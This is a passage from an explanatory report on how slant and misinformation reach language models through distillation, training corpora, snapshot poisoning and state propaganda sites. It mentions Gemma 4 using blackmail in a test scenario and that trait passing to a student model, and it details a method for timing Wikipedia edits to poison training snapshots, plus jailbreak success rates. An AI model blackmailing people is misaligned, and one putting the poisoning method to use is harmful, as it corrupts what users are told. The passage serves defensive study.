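A student model can inherit a slant from a teacher even when the two don't share a base model. In 2026 Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained students on a teacher's answers after removing every prompt and answer that mentioned a given trait, and found that the students still picked up some of the teacher's traits, which researchers call hereditary. A follow-up experiment tested Chinese censorship, with Qwen3.5 9B as the teacher and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B as the student. Because the two models come from different companies, subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation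 for any censorship the student picked up.

The teacher answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. A filter found only four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and the experimenter removed them. The student then answered 90 questions about such subjects, and another model counted how many documented facts the student denied. In two further versions, the experimenter added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000, with answers from either Qwen or Google's Gemma 3.

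| What the Llama student trained on | Documented facts it denied |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | about 1% |
| Qwen's answers, with sensitive Chinese subjects removed | about 35% |
| Qwen's answers, plus its answers to 660 prompts about China | 48% |
| Qwen's answers, plus Gemma's answers to the same 660 prompts | about 5% |

Qwen itself denied about 44%, so the student learned most of the teacher's falsehoods about China from answers on other subjects. Nobody knows exactly how, but early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may pass on the habit. That would be ordinary generalisation of the kind that overlapping features produce.

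This is a serious problem for the newsroom's distillation plan, which relied on deleting the bad answers, because deletion was not enough here. Adding another model's honest answers on the sensitive subjects worked much better, though the 660 prompts made up only about 3% of the data. Those answers may have hidden the slant without removing it, since the experiment did not test whether later training brought it back.

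The same experimenter got different results with other traits. Gemma 4 used blackmail nearly every time in a test scenario designed to tempt it to. Training Nvidia's Nemotron on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but the same training had almost no effect on a Qwen base model. Deleting the role-playing prompts from the data made no difference, while replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's cut Nemotron's rate to about 9%.

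Whether a trait passes on depends on the trait and the student, so a single pairing like CTGT's is not enough to show that distillation is safe in general. The subject of the prompts may matter too. CTGT specialises in financial reasoning, and if its training data was mostly calculations, it would have contained little of the political writing that may have passed the habit to Llama.

Arete could have a similar problem, because Nous also used a teacher model. Any slant in that teacher could reach Arete through the training data, and a test for Chinese propaganda would probably not detect it.

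### Removing a slant or replacing it

Perplexity said that R1 1776 provides unbiased, accurate and factual information. Nous openly aimed for Western values, a change from 2024, when its report on the earlier model Hermes 3 called that model "neutrally-aligned".

Some of the questions that such projects deal with are factual. For example, documents and witnesses show that soldiers shot civilians in Beijing in June 1989. Other questions are about values, such as whether a government should put social stability ahead of individual freedom. A few fall in between, such as whether China is an autocracy. That depends on the definition, although China meets all the usual ones in political science.

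There is a good case for developers stating their values openly. Post-training has to teach a model some way of handling contested questions, so even a developer who calls the result neutral has made choices. Nous Research argues that the leading labs share a remarkably similar worldview and have all shown political bias. When a developer declares its aim and publishes its training data, users can at least see what it intended. Values and facts are also hard to separate in practice, because a developer usually needs some commitment to free expression before it will train a model to describe a massacre that a government wants forgotten.

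The case against is that a single score mixes factual corrections with changes in the model's opinions. If propaganda answers fall by 21 percentage points, both may contribute to the drop, but only the corrections clearly remove misinformation. A judge could also mark a true statement as propaganda because officials often repeat it. For example, the Chinese government often boasts of having lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, and the World Bank's figures broadly support the claim. Nous's own complaint about uniformity also applies, since bringing Qwen in line with Western models makes the available models more alike.

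A newsroom could handle this by testing matters of record and questions of value separately. It would check answers on matters of record against documents, and include matching questions about Western governments, because a model that answers directly about detention in Xinjiang but vaguely about Guantánamo Bay has exchanged one slant for another. For questions of value, it would check whether the answer describes the main positions fairly and says who holds them. In the bushfire story, the number of people charged is a matter of record, but how much space a summary gives to arson, drought and climate change is partly an editorial judgement.

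On matters of record, retraining also depends on whether the model ever learned the truth. The facts about Tiananmen appear all over the web outside China, so a Chinese model has probably been trained on them, and retraining may only need to get it to repeat them. A model that learned about the bushfire arrests mainly from false posts has far fewer accurate accounts to draw on. Correcting it would be closer to Slocum and colleagues' task of teaching a new belief than to Perplexity's task of eliciting one the model had already learned.

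## One's own data in practice: cost, size and contamination

For a claim like the one about the bushfire arrests, the newsroom might prefer to pretrain a model on text it has chosen. That takes a lot of computing and far more text than it owns, and the text it gets from elsewhere contains errors too.

### What a run costs

Developers measure training in GPU hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. That comes to $40,000 at $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used to calculate a cost of $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, cost far more. Its developers estimated that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter version takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips,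 or 8.8 million GPU hours.

Nous Research, by contrast, fine-tuned Arete-27B on 52.8 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 550 billion that each *Alignment Pretraining* model trained on. Arete has about four times as many parameters, though, and the computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, each pretraining run took about 2,700 times as much computing. If Nous went through its data twice, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, the ratio is about 1,300.

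| Run | Parameters | Tokens | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *Alignment Pretraining* model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, with post-training | 32 billion | about 5.5 trillion | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 8.8 million | $18 million |
| Arete-27B, fine-tuning only (estimate) | 27 billion | 52.8 million | 8 to 15 | $15 to $30 |

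The last row covers only the cost of training. Generating the training answers and testing the result would both cost more, and Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 for the documents needed to plant a single claim. The low-cost training also improved factual accuracy less than tone. According to iXBT, Arete's accuracy score rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of five.

The pretraining figures are too low as well, because they leave out salaries, failed runs and the work of preparing the data. A model trained on 550 billion tokens is weak by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on nearly eleven times as much text, and training on that much at the same efficiency would cost about $430,000.

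A newsroom that pretrains its own model will still find mistakes afterwards. Suppose it removes the bushfire posts from its data, spends $430,000 on pretraining, and then learns that the model gives false information about a flood. It is unlikely to pay for a second run. It will write corrections and fine-tune the model on them, which is the method it had hoped to avoid, though for fewer claims.

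### Few organisations own enough text

In 2023 Bloomberg pretrained a 50-billion-parameter model for finance, which it described in *BloombergGPT*. Although few news companies own more text, the articles and analyses that Bloomberg itself wrote made up only about 5 billion of the 709 billion tokens in the corpus, or 0.7%. About nine-tenths came from the web and public collections.

A newspaper that has published 100 articles a day for 50 years has about 1.8 million articles. At 1,000 tokens each, they contain about 1.8 billion tokens, enough to train a model with about 90 million parameters by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. That model would be smaller than any in the filtering experiments.

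A model trained from scratch on far too little text may not learn to write coherent answers. In a side experiment in *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama 3.2 1B architecture from random weights on 40,000 medical questions and answers. Asked a medical question, the model wrote "the the the" or a row of commas. A second copy, trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, produced strings of digits and equals signs. Both models scored close to zero.

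This is an extreme case, because even at 500 tokens per example, the model was trained on about a thousandth of the text that the rule of thumb recommends. The researchers did not try larger amounts to find how much would be enough. But 40,000 examples is plenty for fine-tuning. The same medical data improved published Llama models' results on medical tests because those models could already write.

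Sasaki and colleagues ran the test to justify their main method, which tries to get the benefit of chosen data without pretraining. It starts from a published model and trains it to forget everything except the chosen data. The training minimises

λ · E[log p(x) for text x that the model writes itself] + (1 − λ) · E[−log p(x) for the chosen data]

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text, E is an average, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term lowers the probability of whatever the model tends to write, which pushes it towards choosing tokens at random. The second is ordinary fine-tuning. A program then replaces any near-random answer with a fixed refusal.

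The method worked well against harmful requests. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on medical data alone raised the success rate of prompts designed to get around its safety training from 18% to 60% on one test set. With the forgetting term, the rate was 0.1%. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the model on just 400 general instructions, the rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities but does not fully erase them.

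It would also do little to remove the bushfire claim, because the claim is news and a newsroom would choose news as the data to keep. The models kept some general abilities closely related to the chosen data, such as answering everyday health questions after training on medicine.

So the newsroom has to borrow most of its corpus.

### Editing Wikipedia before the snapshot

Nearly every general corpus includes Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but a false edit can still reach a model, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site and publishes regular snapshots for them to use. If a false edit is in place when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot for good, even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

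The attacker therefore has to know when the program will reach a given article, and this turns out to be easy to predict. English snapshots begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that hardly changes from one snapshot to the next, and the job takes nearly a day. For article i, the attacker can estimate

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

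where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, which Wikimedia announces, and the bracket is how long after the start the programs reached the article last time. In most cases the predictions were correct to within about half an hour.

An attacker has to make a false edit before the snapshot is taken, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker who chose the best time could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

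The estimate is low in that it assumes only one attempt per article, but it also ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone editing at that rate. The researchers say that such large shares are unlikely in practice. For 35 other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier to attack because their snapshots take less time and run at a steadier pace. Models in smaller languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which adds to the problem for a newsroom that publishes in one.

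Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to calculate that an attacker could reach 0.27% (more exactly 0.28%) of the OLMo corpus. Carlini and colleagues had counted articles, but Zhang and colleagues treated the number as a share of tokens. An attacker would have to replace the full text of every vulnerable article to control 0.28% of the tokens, and would control far less by changing one sentence in each.

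A small share of false text can be enough to change a model when nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, but accurate reports contradict a false arson count. Wikipedia also has only a handful of articles that would mention the 2019–20 arrests, far fewer than the false passages Churina and colleagues needed. Editing them all would probably not change a model much unless other sites copied the edits. The risk is greater for obscure subjects that few sources besides Wikipedia cover.

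The newsroom can reduce the risk cheaply by comparing consecutive snapshots and dropping any sentence that appears in only one of them. It should also prefer a corpus that stores text over one that stores only web addresses, because a new owner can take over an address and change its content. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of the images in a set of 400 million image links had changed since the set's release. An attacker could buy some of the expired domains in such a set for $1,000. But in a sample of a few thousand domains, the researchers found no sign that anyone had done so maliciously.

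### What filters catch

Developers clean a web corpus by removing duplicates, broken markup, very improbable text and offensive language. Deduplication helps only partly against misinformation, since it removes exact copies of the bushfire post but not versions that people rewrote before posting. The other filters depend on the form of the text, so a false claim in good English passes them.

Zhang and colleagues note that rule-based filters can also do harm by removing the experiences of marginalised people along with the abuse, and that checking every document by hand is virtually impossible. Developers also relax filters for sources they trust. For example, OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

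In principle, a filter for false claims would not have to be very precise. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 passages about the fires are false, and that a classifier removes 90% of the false passages and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. It would remove 90 false passages and 4,995 true ones, leaving 10 false passages among 94,905 true ones. The false share would fall from 0.1% to about 0.01%, and on most subjects the web has enough true passages that losing 5% would matter little.

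Removing 90% of the false posts is the hard part, because the classifier would need correct information to identify them. A language model used as the classifier might have learned the same false claim from the same posts.

### Russian propaganda and chatbot answers

The best-known case of suspected contamination is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that its real target is the crawlers that gather text for AI models.

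Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes a similar argument from McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi believes that state-backed outlets often imitate legitimate media mainly to get false claims into AI models.

NewsGuard tested this in March 2025. It presented ten leading chatbots with 15 false claims from the network, phrasing each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request to write misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to articles from the network.

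Later that year Maxim Alyukov and co-workers got a much lower figure when they tested four chatbots. They found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed. They attribute these answers to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search returns only propaganda.

At least part of the gap arises because the two tests used different questions and two of NewsGuard's three versions pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. NewsGuard's figure is probably closer to what someone looking for propaganda would get, and the other test's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary reader would get.

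Neither test shows that the network changed any model's weights. Most chatbots search the web when asked about current events, and an answer that links to a Pravda article almost certainly drew on a page the chatbot had just fetched. To test the training data, someone would have to run the models with search switched off. The best evidence that state propaganda reaches the weights is still Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media.

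Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning controls what a search returns. In the first week of January 2020, an assistant whose weights were free of misinformation could have searched for the arson arrests and found mostly the false posts. The newsroom can fix this by restricting the search to its own archive and a list of trusted sites. This is cheap and works equally well with a downloaded model.

### Text written by other models

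Developers increasingly add synthetic text, written or rewritten by a language model, to their corpora. This can bring one company's slant into another company's pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* controlled its data more tightly than most, yet it used six models from five other organisations to write about 11 billion tokens of invented documents.

Nous Research suspects that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra picked up a slant towards Chinese official views from Chinese models whose output NVIDIA had used in training, but it says it does not know for certain. According to iXBT, Nous had planned to use Nemotron to produce the training answers for Arete, found that it already leaned too far towards those views, and chose Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines instead.

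The suspicion is plausible. NVIDIA's documentation for earlier Nemotron models lists data that DeepSeek and Qwen models generated, and the Llama student described earlier picked up denials about China from Qwen's answers on other subjects. But Waight and colleagues showed that ordinary Chinese web pages can produce a similar slant, and Nous compared models on its own test. Semafor's report on CTGT's distilled model is evidence on the other side, though CTGT sells distilled models and so has an interest in showing that distillation is safe. (It told Semafor that the ones it sells do not use Chinese models.)

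Nemotron is one of the few large models on which outsiders could check where the slant came from. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* announces the release of the base model, the post-trained model, the training recipes and data. Someone could put Nous's questions to both models to see whether the slant was there before post-training. Searching the data for answers about Tiananmen would be less conclusive, because a model can pick up a slant from answers on other subjects. A better test would be to train two small models on the published data, one with the Chinese models' output and one without it.

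A synthetic corpus could make a false claim hard for the newsroom to find. If the model that rewrote the web articles had learned the claim of 183 arrests from the Facebook posts, it might add that figure to an article whose original did not contain it.

### What "from scratch" means to governments

Governments that fund their own models usually want freedom from foreign misinformation, good coverage of local languages and a model that no foreign company can withdraw. To judge whether a model is really national, they have to decide what counts as training from scratch, which South Korea found difficult.

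In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models. At the start of 2026, the head of a rival start-up claimed that one of them, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Zhipu had published. He pointed to similarities between some of the two models' normalisation weights, numbers that rescale a model's internal signals. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and he apologised.

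Simple mathematics shows why this evidence was weak. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. For two independent lists of numbers with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine similarity (a measure on which 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction) is about

m² / (m² + s²)

If s is a fifth of m, this comes to 0.96, so two models with nothing in common would look almost identical by this test. A fairer comparison would subtract the means first, or use weights that start at random values around zero.

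Another team, Naver, had used an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard component and that its own language model was original. The ministry accepted outside designs but wanted the teams to train the weights themselves, so it dropped Naver from the programme in January 2026.

That rule is sensible for a programme meant to build national skills, but it does little to keep out misinformation. An image encoder would have almost no influence on what a model writes about arson arrests. A model trained from random weights on text written by Qwen would satisfy the rule and could still pick up Qwen's account of Tiananmen. To keep out misinformation, the ministry would need to ask where the text came from.

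AI Singapore, a national research programme, pretrained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 for the languages of Southeast Asia, but based later versions on published models from Google and Meta. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had further pretrained on about 100 billion tokens in seven regional languages.

This is a reasonable use of limited money, because a published model has general ability that a small national corpus cannot provide. But Alibaba has not published a base version of Qwen3-32B, so unless it supplied one privately, AI Singapore started from the post-trained assistant, including any slant that post-training had added. Burmese or Thai web text would contradict some official Chinese accounts but not others, much as the fine-tuning on Ugandan languages did. The added languages might also make a slant harder to find, since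 a tester would need to ask questions in all of them.

Companies make the same choice on a smaller scale. Semafor reports that American firms increasingly customise or distil Chinese models, while financial companies hesitate because inherited censorship might distort answers about, for example, risk in Chinese property. Arcee, a small American company, pretrained its own models. Interconnects' *Latest open artifacts 17* reports that Arcee trained the two smaller models in its Trinity family on 10 trillion tokens. It trained the largest, which has 400 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Arcee put the cost of the whole family at about $20 million, which is low for models of that size but far beyond a newsroom's budget.

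### Models with published data

The middle option is a model whose developer has published the training data along with the weights. Olmo 3 and Apertus are examples, and Nemotron mostly qualifies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) describes the family as having open weights, training data and recipes. Interconnects, an independent newsletter, said NVIDIA had published the vast majority of the data for an earlier release.

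Published training data lets the newsroom search for a claim before deciding how to deal with it. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match an Olmo model's answer word for word. If the model said that police had arrested 183 arsonists, the tool might find the copied posts. It would be less useful for invented figures such as 133, which the posts did not contain.

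Counting the false and accurate passages also helps a newsroom choose a remedy. If the corpus has 40 false passages and 4,000 accurate ones, the model probably gives the right answer most of the time, and a small set of corrections may be enough. If it has 40 false passages and two accurate ones, the newsroom has to teach the model something new, which takes thousands of varied documents. A newsroom that has only the weights can't count the passages, so it has to guess which case applies.

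Removing the false passages from the corpus doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint seldom saves much computation, because web text is usually in random order and only a very early checkpoint would predate all the false passages.
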